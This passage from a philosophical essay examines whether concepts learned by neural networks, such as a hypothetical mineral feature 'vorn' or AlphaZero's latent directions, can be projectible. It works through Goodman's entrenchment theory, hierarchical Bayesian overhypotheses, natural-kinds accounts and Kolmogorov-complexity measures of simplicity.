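To show what parent predicates contribute, Goodman compared "marble in bag B" with "marble in zig A", where zig A is a haphazard selection of marbles from places such as a gutter, a museum and a child's pocket. Suppose nobody has ever made a prediction with either predicate, so neither has earned any entrenchment. People have made many predictions about bagfuls, as when they judge a sack of beans by a handful, but nobody makes predictions about zigfuls. "Marble in bag B" therefore inherits much more entrenchment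 than "marble in zig A", which inherits almost none. If three marbles from each have turned out red, we have more reason to expect a red fourth marble from the bag than from the zig, which matches what almost anyone would say.

Goodman used inherited entrenchment only to compare predicates with about equal earned entrenchment. Without that limit, a newly invented predicate could take precedence over "green" or "granite" because of predictions that people had made about other classes.

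Inheritance can settle one case that earned entrenchment left open. Neither "vorn" nor its contrived rival "norv" has earned any entrenchment of its own. But mineralogists have long sorted samples by their spectra and made predictions about the resulting classes, so "class of samples that share a spectral pattern" has a record. It applies to the class of vorn samples but not to the class of norv samples, because norv samples tested before *t* lack the pattern and the later ones have it. So "vorn" inherits more entrenchment than "norv".

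This assumes that a pattern only a network can detect is a spectral pattern in the mineralogists' sense. Dorst's worry about "green" also applies to the phrase "spectral pattern". Mineralogists have applied the phrase only to patterns that people could pick out, and their past usage doesn't determine whether it extends to the network's pattern. Inheritance also doesn't break the tie between two networks that group the same samples differently, because both groupings inherit from the same parent.

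### Overhypotheses

Parent predicates also let evidence about some classes bear on others. Suppose bag B comes from a stack of bags. Someone empties ten of the other bags and finds only white marbles in some and only black marbles in the rest. Then they draw one red marble from bag B. A single draw would normally be weak evidence about the rest of a bag, but here it makes "all the marbles in bag B are red" quite credible.

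The ten bags matter because they support a more general hypothesis, "every bagful in stack S is uniform in colour", without any evidence from bag B. Goodman called this an overhypothesis of the hypothesis that every marble in bag B is red, because "bagful in stack S" is a parent predicate of "marble in bag B" and "uniform in colour" is a parent predicate of "red".

An overhypothesis lends more support if it is itself more projectible. Goodman showed why he needed this condition with a made-up predicate, "bagleet", which applies to naval fleets and to the bagful of marbles in bag B. Suppose every fleet examined so far is all one colour. "Every bagleet is uniform in colour" then has many positive instances and is formally an overhypothesis about bag B, but the colours of fleets give us no reason to expect the marbles to match each other. Goodman attributes this to the poor entrenchment of "bagleet",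 which leaves the overhypothesis with hardly any projectibility and so hardly any support to lend.

The amount of evidence for an overhypothesis and its specificity also matter. Ten uniform bags support an overhypothesis better than two. "Every bagful in stack S is uniform in colour" bears more directly on bag B than "every bagful in the county is uniform in colour", and if evidence about the stack conflicts with evidence about the county, the evidence about the stack should count for more. But a narrower overhypothesis usually has fewer instances supporting it, and Goodman offered no formula for weighing support against specificity.

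Overhypotheses can also count against a hypothesis. If the ten bags had all held a mixture of colours, they would have supported the negative overhypothesis "every bagful in stack S is mixed in colour", which would make "all the marbles in bag B are red" less credible even after two or three red draws.

Goodman argued that indirect evidence of this kind, however plentiful, can add much to a new predicate's standing only if the predicate has a well-entrenched parent. An overhypothesis has to contain a parent of the predicate in question. If one of the parents were well entrenched, the predicate would already have inherited some of its standing. So if a predicate has no standing even after we count inheritance, its parents must all be poorly entrenched. Any overhypothesis that contains them must then have low projectibility, and it can add almost nothing to the predicate's standing, whatever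 evidence supports it.

### A statistical version

Goodman's account is qualitative. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the marble example into a statistical model of how people, especially children, generalize from very little data. They use "overhypothesis" more loosely than Goodman did, to mean any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers.

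The model's bottom level is the marbles drawn so far. The next level is the mix of colours in each bag, which the learner has to infer. The level above that consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*, that describe the stack as a whole. The number *b* is the average share of red marbles across all the bags, and *a* measures how mixed the individual bags are. If *a* is small, each bag is nearly all one colour, and if it is large, each bag has roughly the same mix as the whole stack. Each pair of values for *a* and *b* is an overhypothesis.

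If we know *a* and *b*, we can treat them as a stock of imaginary earlier draws from the new bag: *a* marbles, of which a share *b* were red. One real red marble adds one to the reds and one to the total, so the probability that the next marble is red is

$$\frac{ab+1}{a+1}.$$

Suppose half of all marbles are red, so *b* = 0.5. In a stack with *a* = 0.1, drawing one red marble raises the probability that the next is red from 0.5 to 1.05/1.1, or about 0.95. In a stack with *a* = 10, it raises the probability only to 6/11, or about 0.55. Someone who knows that *a* is 10 would have to draw 100 red marbles in a row to reach 0.95.

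The learner does not have to know *a* in advance, because they can infer it from other bags. Suppose they draw two marbles from each of ten other bags, and the two match every time. With only two colours and *b* at 0.5, the same formula gives the chance of a match in any one bag. The chance of ten matches is then about 0.63 if *a* = 0.1 and about 0.002 if *a* = 10, so the ten samples favor the uniform stack by a factor of about 270. The learner can use what they inferred about *a* to predict the contents of a bag that nobody has opened.

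Kemp and colleagues compared the model with a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues. Participants imagined exploring an island and meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, a brown-skinned, obese man. They concluded that most of the tribe were brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, and they often explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but vary in weight. Kemp and colleagues gave their model data on 20 other tribes with that pattern. After one observation of a new tribe, the model's estimate of the share with brown skin was 0.99. A version that could not learn about tribes in general, with *a* fixed at 1 and *b* at 0.5, gave 0.75 for both features.

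Children seem to acquire overhypotheses from similarly small samples. Over eight weeks, Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds the names of four made-up kinds of object, using two examples of each that had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. The children then saw an object of a new kind and chose which of three others belonged with it. They picked the one with the same shape 70% of the time in one experiment and 65% in a second, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Children of that age do not normally do this. They had apparently learned that kinds of object tend to be uniform in shape. The model reproduced the general pattern from the same eight objects.

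Kemp and colleagues also asked how best to divide a fixed number of observations. With 64 draws, the model learned most about whether bags are uniform from two draws in each of 32 bags. It learned much less from 32 draws in each of two bags, and nothing from one draw in each of 64 bags, because one marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match. This suggests that testing many of a network's features briefly, each in at least two settings, is a better way to learn whether to trust its features in general than testing one exhaustively.

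### Which parent?

The same reasoning applies to a machine concept such as the direction in AlphaZero's latent space behind the queen retreat to c1, which Schut and colleagues loosely described as manoeuvring across the whole board. A hypothesis might be that this kind of regrouping keeps the advantage in every position that scores high on that direction. If someone has confirmed this in one position, how strongly that success supports the hypothesis depends on the concept's parent.

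One parent, "plan in a chess middlegame", has been used for centuries, but a plan that wins in one position often loses in a similar one. If we treat each plan as a bag and its successes and failures as colours, *a* is large. With *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.5, the chance that the plan works in the next position is 0.55.

Another parent is "feature of this network that passed earlier tests". Suppose researchers have kept a record of such features and found that nearly every one either goes on working or goes on failing. Then *a* is small, and with *a* = 0.1 the chance is 0.95. (The record would have to include features that passed early and failed later. A list of the ones still in use would be misleading.)

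The concept also belongs to another parent class, the directions that the search produced. Schut and colleagues discarded 97.6% of these directions because another network could not learn them. If most of the discarded directions were useless, *b* is low for this parent class, and one success should give us less confidence in the concept.

All of these predicates are parents of the same concept. Goodman's factors don't settle which one to use, because "plan in a chess middlegame" is by far the best entrenched but "feature of this network that passed earlier tests" is more specific. The difficulty for a typical machine concept is therefore that it has too many parents and they conflict, though Goodman's argument about strange predicates might suggest that it has none worth having. Statisticians call this the reference class problem, and reliabilists face a version of it when they have to say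 which type of process produced a belief.

The best reply is that a model can also learn the grouping. In an extension of their work, Kemp and colleagues let the model sort categories into kinds, each with its own *a* and *b*. They didn't specify which categories belonged together or how many kinds there were, but they built in a preference for fewer kinds. They gave the model two examples from each of four categories. Two categories contained solid things that matched in shape, and two contained non-solid things that matched in material. The model found both kinds and generalized by shape for a new solid object and by material for a new non-solid one. A similar model could sort a network's features by their test results, so the choice of parent would rest partly on evidence. It might find, for example, that features from the late layers, but not the early ones, remain reliable at new hospitals.

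That would take results on many features, and the human study of AlphaZero's new concepts covered only 13. The method also needs someone to choose the respects in which cases can be alike. Kemp and colleagues assume that their learner can recognize a new shape as a shape and a new colour as a colour. The statistics would have worked equally well if they had recorded colours as "grue" and "bleen" instead. Every bag of green marbles emptied before *t* was also uniformly grue, so the model would have learned that bags are uniform in whether their marbles are grue or bleen. After one grue marble from a new bag, it would have predicted that marbles from that bag first examined after *t* would be grue too, and therefore blue.

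The model doesn't solve Goodman's riddle, and Kemp and colleagues don't claim it does. They deny that a model can generate overhypotheses "out of thin air", since someone has to supply the assumptions at the top level. Goodman's theory has a similar gap. Dorst invents the word "protoprojectible", which applies to projectible hypotheses before a certain date and to unprojectible ones after it. Until that date, the record fits "entrenched hypotheses are projectible" and "entrenched hypotheses are protoprojectible" equally well. Goodman could prefer "projectible" because it is the better entrenched word, but that would assume the rule he was trying to support. Dorst does not consider this crippling, and it is hard to see how any theory of induction could avoid starting from some assumption.

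### Kahane's critique

Kahane (1965), in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, agreed with Goodman that earlier attempts to solve the riddle had failed. He noted that hardly anyone had examined Goodman's own solution, and argued that it failed too. He offered counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts that he considered vital. Goodman's rules at that time eliminated hypotheses in steps. In the exchange that followed, Kahane argued that nobody could make the idea of conflict between hypotheses clear enough for those rules, and that two proposed repairs were too strong.

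To know that two hypotheses conflict, we have to know something about cases that nobody has examined. For example, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give incompatible results only if someone first examines an emerald after *t*. If miners had already found the last emerald on Earth, both hypotheses would be true. This matters little for emeralds, because everyone expects to find more.

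Conflicts between hypotheses are harder to rule out when one of them uses a machine concept. The vorn hypothesis and the granite hypothesis conflict only if some sample is both vorn and granite. A geologist can often tell from the meanings of two familiar terms whether anything could fall under both, but nobody knows what "vorn" means in that sense. The laboratory can run the network on every granite spectrum in its files, but even if it finds no overlap, the vorn hypothesis may later stop being projectible if a new sample turns out to be both vorn and granite.

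In 1970 Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler replaced the eliminations with the override rule, but the attacks continued. Dorst mentions a series by Zabludowski that ran from 1974 to 1982, and calls Goodman and Ullian's replies equally brilliant. Creath's *A Query on Entrenchment* raised another obstacle to applying the theory, but granted that its defenders had answered varied attacks ingeniously. The need for so many repairs is some evidence against the exact rules. It is weaker evidence against inheritance, since someone could reject every version of the override rule and still think that "marble in bag B" deserves more trust than "marble in zig A".

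### Do a network's own predictions count?

So far we have assumed that "vorn" has no record of its own, so its standing must come from related concepts. But a network may have used the feature "vorn" names in millions of predictions. If those count as projections, "vorn" does have its own record, possibly a longer one than "granite" has.

By the letter of Goodman's definition, a network that computes a score for a spectrum and passes it to the next layer has not actually projected a hypothesis. Actual projection requires someone to formulate a hypothesis overtly and adopt it, and the network has not formulated one. It isn't enough that someone could have done so.

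Dorst gives a reason not to rely too heavily on this. Goodman admitted that his distinction between projective and other uses of a predicate was inexact. In his reply to Barker and Achinstein, he seems to have dropped the requirement that uses be projective and treated entrenchment simply as tradition of use. If entrenchment depends only on use, it is not obvious why only human use should count.

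A better reason to exclude the network's predictions is that anyone with enough computers could produce as many as they liked. An engineer could relabel a set of photographs in terms of "grue" and "bleen", train a network on them and have it make a billion predictions within a week. Olson's *Similarity, Properties and Concepts* objects to Goodman by imagining a person from a culture like ours that has a long, rich practice of projecting "grue" instead of "green". Olson argues that Goodman would have no winning argument that our predictions are warranted and this person's are not. A defender of Goodman could once have answered that no such culture exists, but that answer is no help if machine predictions count, because an engineer could produce such a practice.

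Olson's own solution is that people can see, without relying on any concept, how green things resemble one another, while grue things need not be alike. This doesn't help with concepts in M − H, since people may see no resemblance among the cases that such a concept groups together.

The number of predictions also doesn't show that the feature is a good one. Dorst recounts a disagreement between Goodman and W. V. Quine, who suggested that natural selection had shaped people to notice the classes that matter in nature. Goodman replied that "green" and "grue" had been equally advantageous up to now, so selection could not have distinguished them. In training, too, every case that the engineers used to adjust the weights came before *t*, so a feature and its contrived counterpart would have reduced the error equally. Goodman was content to base induction on what he called "chance choices sanctified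 by habit". But those were our own habits, which we can't easily set aside while we reason. We aren't tied to a network's habits in this way, and we are still trying to decide whether to adopt them.

A machine concept can still acquire a record if people use it. A laboratory can label the direction "vorn", write down that all vorn samples dissolve, and plan its work on that basis. This is an overt projection, and it doesn't require anyone to understand what vorn samples have in common, just as people made predictions about gold for thousands of years without knowing what gold was.

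Using an AI system would entrench one of its concepts only if users projected the class that concept picks out. A technician who relies on the network's final verdict that a sample will dissolve projects the class of samples that get that verdict, which depends on many features together. Even very wide use of a system's outputs would therefore not entrench any particular concept inside it. Language models complicate this a little because they can write out a hypothesis before a test, which looks much like overt formulation. But a hypothesis in ordinary words mostly uses predicates that people have already projected.

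### When a new concept contradicts an old one

Inherited entrenchment doesn't help a newly labelled "vorn" against "granite", because it only separates predicates with similar records of their own. The older concept wins any direct conflict, however much evidence accumulates for the new one. If grandmasters had applied this rule to the position with the queen retreat, they would have had to prefer attacking a weakened king, which players have done successfully for centuries. According to Schut and colleagues, that would have thrown away White's advantage.

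Goodman's defenders can reply that the rule protects the old concept only until someone tests a case where the old and new concepts predict different results. If the laboratory puts the sample that is both granite and vorn in the acid and the sample dissolves, "all granite resists" has a counterexample and is eliminated, so it can no longer override the vorn hypothesis. A chess player can run the same kind of test by playing out the line.

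This reply is weaker where a test is slow or dangerous. If a network's feature suggests that a patient will react badly to a standard drug, and the drug's long record suggests otherwise, the only decisive test may be to give the patient the drug. It is also weaker for statistical hypotheses, which include most of what people want from a scientific network. One sample that dissolves does not violate the hypothesis "most granite resists", so the old concept could survive a long run of failures.

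A graded version of the theory would avoid some of this. In the model that Kemp and colleagues use, prior standing works like a stock of imaginary draws, which real draws eventually outweigh. Suppose related classes lead us to expect that only a tenth of vorn samples will dissolve, and this expectation counts as ten imaginary draws (*a* = 10). If we then test 500 vorn samples and all of them dissolve, the probability that the next one dissolves is 501/510, or about 0.98. The model doesn't settle the granite case as it stands, because it assumes that each marble comes from a single bag, and the granite sample belongs to two classes. But a theory built on it could treat 50,000 vorn samples as better evidence than 500, which Goodman's override rule cannot do.

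## The natural-kinds view: a concept projects when a mechanism holds its properties together

Even a graded version of Goodman's theory starts from what people have predicted before, whereas the natural-kinds view starts from what things are like in the world. On this view, "granite" is fit for induction because of what granite is and how it forms, and would be just as fit if nobody had ever made a prediction about it. "Vorn" could then have been projectible from the day the network formed it, if the samples it groups belong together in nature.

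The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) defines a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than human interests and actions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a contrasting example, things that are both round and green. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls all qualify but have nothing else in common, so finding seeds in one gives us no reason to expect seeds in the rest.

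*Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024) distinguishes three places where a predicate might be entrenched: in a language, as Goodman held, in human cognition, or in the world. We can find out what is entrenched in a language or in human cognition by studying people. We have no such direct access to the divisions in nature, so anyone who bases projectibility on them still has to explain how we can identify them.

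### Quine on similarity

W. V. Quine's 1969 essay "Natural Kinds" traces entrenchment to cognition. Quine called a predicate projectible if it is true of all and only the things of a kind, and he explained kinds in terms of similarity. We expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue because green things seem more alike to us than grue things do.

Quine thought we had some reason to trust this impression. Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces a passage in which he calls the sense of similarity an animal endowment. He presumes that natural selection produced it, insofar as it fits nature's regularities well enough for our simple inductions to succeed reasonably often. Animals that grouped foods or predators badly would have left fewer descendants.

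Goodman's reply, that "green" and "grue" have been equally advantageous so far, applies here too. Hatef adds that selection favours what helps an animal survive, which may not be what is true, and that our sense of similarity developed for medium-sized objects. That sense of similarity is also odd in some ways. People say an ellipse is like a circle but not that a circle is like an ellipse. Measured by how often people confuse letters, C can be more similar to O than W is to itself.

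Quine expected mature sciences to stop relying on this sense and, as Buckner quotes him, to "slough off the muddy old notion of kind or similarity piecemeal". For example, early classifications of the chemical elements relied heavily on colour, but chemists now use atomic number, which nobody can see. Hatef describes a similar but smaller change among people who study fish. Beginners sort fish by form, while experts also consider how the fish live.

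Evolution did not shape a trained network, so Quine's reassurance does not extend to its features. Training is also a form of selection, since it keeps whatever reduces the error, and this offers some reassurance, but only about cases like the training data. An animal's sense of similarity has to serve it in feeding, fighting and finding its way in changing surroundings, whereas a network may have to predict only one label in one collection of data. If most of the soluble minerals in that collection came from a museum whose lamp leaves a faint line in every spectrum recorded there, a feature that tracked the lamp would also reduce the error.

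Buckner points out that Quine's argument gives us a practical reason to start from inborn similarity but doesn't show that other features are unprojectible. Humans faced little evolutionary pressure to predict how proteins fold, so a network might even have a better starting point. It is therefore a weak objection to "vorn" that its samples don't look alike to anyone. But atomic number came with a theory that explained why it mattered, whereas "vorn" has neither a theory nor an evolutionary history to support it.

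### Boyd's property clusters

Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds could supply what is missing. An older account relied on essences, such as water's molecular structure, H₂O, which explains the other properties that samples of water share. Biological species do not fit that account because they seem to have no intrinsic property that could serve as an essence. Boyd (1991) proposed that many scientific kinds are homeostatic property clusters, sets of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. "Homeostatic" comes from physiology, where it describes processes such as those that keep body temperature steady.

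Such a kind is defined by a cluster of properties and the mechanisms that make them occur together. A member may lack some of the properties. Boyd holds that the causal structure of the world, not convention, fixes what belongs in the cluster. He also holds that induction succeeds only when we fit our categories to that structure, which he calls the accommodation thesis. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) stress that this leaves a role for human interests. People choose which similarities to classify by, but their classes support inferences only if causal features of the world produce those similarities.

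*Natural Kindness* (Slater 2014) discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that shows why a mechanism might matter. A roulette wheel lands on red 100 times in a row, and we have watched only the first 50 spins. The run of 100 reds would explain why we have seen only red, but if we know the wheel is fair, we have no reason to bet on red for the 51st spin. Peacocke concludes that inferring that later spins will land on red also requires some condition that explains *why* every spin does, such as a magnet under the red pockets.

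Boyd's mechanisms are conditions of this type. Suppose one mechanism produces the properties P, Q, R, S and T. If we find P, Q and R together in a new case, the same mechanism has probably produced them, so we can expect S and T. This would also explain how scientists sometimes generalize from very few cases. As Hatef recounts, Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron on a fairly small number of oil drops, and Erwin Chargaff based a rule about the composition of all DNA on nine types of organism. In the marble model, knowing that electrons form a kind is like knowing that *a* is close to zero, so one draw is nearly as good as 100. But Hatef notes that this can't tell us which predicates are projectible, because we have to know we are dealing with a kind before we can trust so small a sample.

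Traces of chromium or vanadium make emeralds green by absorbing light of other colours, and this process does not depend on when anyone first examines the stone. So there is a mechanism behind "all emeralds are green" and none behind "all emeralds are grue". A native speaker of grue could say that chromium makes stones grue, and every stone examined so far would fit that description. On Boyd's view the speaker would be wrong, because what chromium actually does determines which concept projects. This explains what makes "green" projectible, but it doesn't give the speaker a way to discover the mistake.

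### A species and a protein feature

Ravens typically have black feathers, a heavy bill, a wedge-shaped tail and a deep croak. An albino raven lacks the black feathers but is still a raven. Slater quotes Boyd's list of the mechanisms that keep a species' traits together. The members of a species exchange genes with each other but not with other populations, they face common selective pressures, and constraints on development limit how they can vary.

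Because of these mechanisms, someone who hears a raven's croak can expect the bird to have a heavy bill. Knowing the mechanisms also lets us see where that expectation might fail. If the ravens on a remote island have not interbred with mainland ravens for a million years, their bills may be different. We could not foresee this from a long record of successful predictions about mainland ravens alone.

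A network's feature could indicate a similar cluster. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and Buckner discusses the possibility that networks predict this shape from "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns across the whole chain that people may be unable to understand. Suppose a network trained to predict folding responds to a pattern involving 40 positions in the chain. Proteins with this pattern fold quickly, and they turn out to tolerate heat and resist digestive enzymes too. These proteins then share more than the property the network learned to predict, which already makes them unlike the round green things.

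Biochemists would still have to find out why these properties go together. Perhaps the 40 amino acids touch one another in the folded protein and lock it into shape. If so, the pattern should work for any protein, including one that a chemist designs from scratch. But the proteins may instead descend from a single ancestor that happened to have all three properties, in which case the pattern would be a good guide to other descendants but not to designed proteins. Or perhaps one laboratory supplied most of these proteins and tested them under unusually mild conditions, and the cluster might disappear when anyone else measured them.

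All of these explanations fit the original data. To choose between them, researchers could repeat the measurements elsewhere, look for the pattern in unrelated proteins, and replace some of the 40 amino acids to see whether the protein still tolerates heat. The experimental view relies on tests like this last one.

### Where a mechanism ends

Boyd's account assumes that the world divides into mechanisms independently of us, which Carl Craver disputed in 2009. According to Slater, Craver argued that researchers may lump two supposed kinds together or split them depending on which mechanism they consult, and that human perspectives and conventions affect where they draw the mechanism's boundaries. For example, a chemist might regard the contacts between the 40 amino acids as the whole mechanism. A cell biologist might include chaperones, the molecules that help proteins fold inside a cell,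 and so treat the same chain in a test tube as a different case.

This makes kinds depend partly on interests, but it doesn't make them arbitrary. The biologist decides that conditions inside a cell are the ones that matter, and the chemistry determines whether the pattern is reliable under those conditions.

Craver's other objection is harder to answer. On Boyd's account, the liver cells of two people belong to one kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But each body has its own mechanism, so the account must also explain what makes these mechanisms the same kind. Citing a further mechanism they share only postpones the problem, and citing similar parts requires an account of kinds of parts. Slater doubts that this regress always ends in something with an essence, such as a molecule.

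A hypothesis about a mechanism is also a generalization and has grue-like rivals, so the regress brings back Goodman's problem. A biochemist who explains the pattern by contacts between amino acids assumes that "amino acid" and "contact" are projectible. Both terms have long been used, so in practice people who look for mechanisms still depend on entrenchment when they describe what they find.

### Stability without a mechanism

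Slater argues that a mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a projectible cluster. His guest room has a thermostat, which is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism. But if the wiring is bad, the thermostat will keep cutting out and the temperature will vary. To predict the temperature, we need to know both that the thermostat exists and that it is likely to stay on.

A cluster can also last without anything to maintain it. Slater borrows an example from Marc Lange, who reports a belief among anthropologists that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A. The suggested explanation is that the small band from whom they all descend happened not to carry the gene variant for type B. This was a historical accident that a slightly warmer winter 12,000 years ago might have prevented. Slater still considers the generalization stable enough for an emergency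 doctor to use, because it doesn't matter to the doctor that history could have gone differently.

Slater therefore replaces the mechanism with what he calls cliquish stability. If five friends always go out together, seeing three of them at the mall is a good reason to think that the other two are there. In the same way, a few properties from a stable cluster are good evidence of the rest. Let $[\phi]x$ mean that *x* has a good many of the properties in the cluster, and let $[\phi_i]x$ mean that *x* has a particular smaller group of them. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many such groups and every relevant supposition *p*,

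$$p \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow\; \big([\phi_i]x \Rightarrow [\phi]x\big).$$

The double arrow stands for "makes it probable that", and the arrow with a box stands for "if this were so, it would be that". (Slater requires the same for suppositions nested inside one another.) The suppositions must be consistent with the laws of nature, and which ones are relevant depends partly on the field of inquiry. For example, a doctor cares whether the patient would have reacted the same way to an earlier transfusion.

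This account fits the protein family well. Common descent could make the pattern reliable among natural proteins even if nothing now holds the three properties together. But whether a cluster is stable depends on what would happen in unobserved circumstances, and for Goodman, deciding such questions is essentially the same problem as his riddle of induction. Scientists often answer them by finding a mechanism, and Slater agrees that finding one can help to establish stability. Dropping the mechanism gives a more general account of what makes a concept projectible, but the account no longer provides a good way to tell which concepts are.

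*Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms (2021)* examines two attempts to repair Boyd's theory. It finds that an account with no reference to causes has too little content to explain some scientific inductions, while an account based on networks of causes depends on human interests, as Boyd's theory does.

### Does "natural" only rename "projectible"?

Buckner remarks that calling "green" projectible only named the solution to Goodman's riddle, since we still had no independent way to recognize projectible predicates. Critics can say the same of "natural". Khalidi, for example, writes that science revises its categories until their members share important properties, and counts projectibility among the marks of an important property. If projectibility is part of what makes a kind natural, we can't explain why "vorn" is projectible by saying that vorn samples form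 a natural kind. Hacking (2007) notes in *Natural Kinds* that Goodman thought of kinds as relevant to one purpose or another and had no use for a general notion of "natural".

The charge is weaker against Boyd's theory, because a claim about a mechanism goes beyond the success of past predictions. The claim that contacts between 40 amino acids hold a protein in shape could be false even if every prediction based on the pattern had so far come true. It also has consequences for designed proteins that nobody could derive from the past predictions alone. The charge is stronger against Slater's version, because saying that a few properties would reliably indicate the rest comes close to saying that inductions from them would succeed. Slater can accept this, since he aims to describe the features a kind needs to be useful for induction and does not claim that kinds justify induction.

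Relying on scientists to identify the natural kinds is similarly circular, because science is itself inductive. Hatef tries to avoid this by appealing to philosophical arguments that scientific kinds are real, but concedes that the circularity returns if those arguments depend on induction. Scorzato, who builds on work by Peter Gärdenfors, tries to use simplicity as an independent standard instead.

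### Kinds in chess

Chess players have made successful predictions about passed pawns and exposed kings for centuries, but no physical mechanism holds the features of such positions together. No such mechanism connects AlphaZero's queen retreat to c1 with the plans that resemble it either. A position has the same prospects on a wooden board as in a computer's memory.

The rules partly serve as a mechanism, because they determine which moves are possible from a position and what result best play would lead to. They don't mention dates, so a plan that is sound in a given position today will still be sound there in 2031. In one way this is better support than a mechanism could give, because mechanisms can break down and the consequences of the rules can't. However, the rules don't guarantee that positions that score high on one of AlphaZero's directions have anything else in common. Regrouping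 might work in each of them for a different reason, in which case they would be no more of a kind than the round green things. The rules settle whether regrouping works in any given position, but in most positions the calculation is too long for anyone to complete.

The rest depends on how strong players play. They reach only a tiny fraction of the legal positions, and in those, certain pawn structures and weaknesses tend to occur together because players learn the same openings and avoid the same mistakes. This causal process is more like the exchange of genes within a species than like the rules of chess. AlphaZero learned from its own games, so its concepts may depend on its own habits and be less reliable in positions from human games.

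Slater's account allows for this, since it counts some clusters as kinds only in a certain context, as when the properties of a type of cell stay together in the body but not in a dish. "Position that calls for regrouping" might be a kind in games between strong players but not among all legal positions. Boyd's account doesn't cover the part that rests on the rules. Its defenders can restrict it to subjects such as biology, but then they must accept that some concepts are projectible without a causal mechanism.

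### Looking for the mechanism behind an unfamiliar concept

If there is a mechanism, people can sometimes find it without understanding the feature that led them to it. The network can sort mineral samples into vorn and not vorn, and a geochemist can then compare the two piles by ordinary methods, without working out what the vorn spectra have in common. Suppose all the vorn samples contain fine grains of carbonate, which acids dissolve. The geochemist now has a reason beyond the 500 earlier tests to expect the next vorn sample to dissolve, and a reason to be careful with any sample whose carbonate is sealed inside quartz.

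In this case, though, "vorn" picks out roughly the samples that contain carbonate, so the record of that familiar class could have supported it. The natural-kinds view would add more if the mechanism had no short description in familiar terms, as might happen with the 40 amino acids. Biochemists could confirm that particular contacts matter and understand why such a pattern can work, but still need the network to identify which proteins have the whole pattern.

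A failed search is harder to interpret, because the mechanism may be absent or just too complicated for the available methods. With a chess concept, there is also no second set of samples to analyse for a hidden cause. Someone who can't see the point of the queen retreat has to play out the line, then do the same for the next position where AlphaZero recommends something similar.

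## The simplicity view: the concept that gives the shortest description wins

When nobody can find a mechanism behind a machine concept, we can still ask how long a hypothesis that uses it must be. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "all emeralds are green if first examined before 2030 and otherwise blue". If simpler hypotheses are better guides, and if simplicity doesn't depend on which words people happen to use, then we could prefer a concept for its simplicity even if nobody had used it before. We would predict with "vorn" because it gave the shortest account of the acid tests, and reject "norv" because its definition needs a date.

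Occam's razor is the preference for simpler hypotheses. Computer scientists have an exact measure of simplicity, and some think a theory built on it solves the problem of induction.

### Counting bits

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the idea of measuring the complexity of data by the length of the shortest computer program that prints them. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes this Kolmogorov complexity as

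$$K_U(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where *U* is a universal computer (one that can run any program), *p* is a program and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a very short program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record itself will do.

Solomonoff used the same idea to assign probabilities before any data come in. Imagine tossing a coin to produce a random program for *U*. The chance that the first $\ell$ tosses spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence *x* is the total chance that the output starts with *x*:

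$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to state starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To find the probability that the symbol after *x* is 1, we divide the prior of *x*1 (*x* followed by 1) by the prior of *x*.

No program can compute *K* for every string. In practice, statisticians often use a two-part code, which comes from the principle of minimum description length. They choose the hypothesis *H* that minimizes

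$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data *D* given the hypothesis. If *H* gives an outcome the probability *q*, recording that outcome costs $-\log_2 q$ bits. An outcome that *H* predicts with certainty costs nothing, one it treats as a coin toss costs one bit, and one it considers a thousand-to-one surprise costs about ten. A crude hypothesis is cheap to state but leaves a lot of data to record, and an elaborate one has the opposite problem.

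In the mineral example, half of the 1,000 samples dissolved, so listing the results without a hypothesis takes 1,000 bits. Given the hypothesis "a sample dissolves if and only if it is vorn", the results take no further bits, since the spectra determine which samples are vorn. But the hypothesis has to define "vorn". If the mineralogists' language has no word for it, they must spell out the network, and even a small network with 100,000 weights at 8 bits each takes 800,000 bits, far more than the list. If the network is already part of the language, defining "vorn" might take only about 10 bits to pick out one of 1,000 numbers in a layer and 7 more for the cut-off, which makes the hypothesis far shorter than the list.

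Adding a network to the language could be justified if the network also helps describe other data. If its features save 1,000 bits on each of 1,000 other collections of data, they save a million bits, more than the 800,000 needed to add the network. This is an attractive way to justify a new concept without centuries of human use. However, whether "vorn" is justified then depends on what else is in the language, which is what Goodman said about "green".

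### Grue in numbers

Suppose that stating the date *t* takes 20 bits, and ignore other small differences in wording. In a language that has "green" and "blue" as basic words, the grue hypothesis is 20 bits longer than the green one. The green hypothesis therefore starts with about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much weight.

In a language that has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, the green hypothesis needs the date instead, so the odds are a million to one in favour of grue. The odds in the two languages differ by a factor of $2^{40}$, about a trillion.

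Emeralds examined before *t* can't settle the disagreement. Both hypotheses predict all 1,000 examined stones with certainty, so $L(D \mid H)$ is zero for both. Their total lengths still differ by 20 bits, as they would after a million stones.

Solomonoff's defenders have a theorem that limits the damage. For any two universal computers *U* and *V*, there is a constant *c* such that, for every string *x*,

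$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

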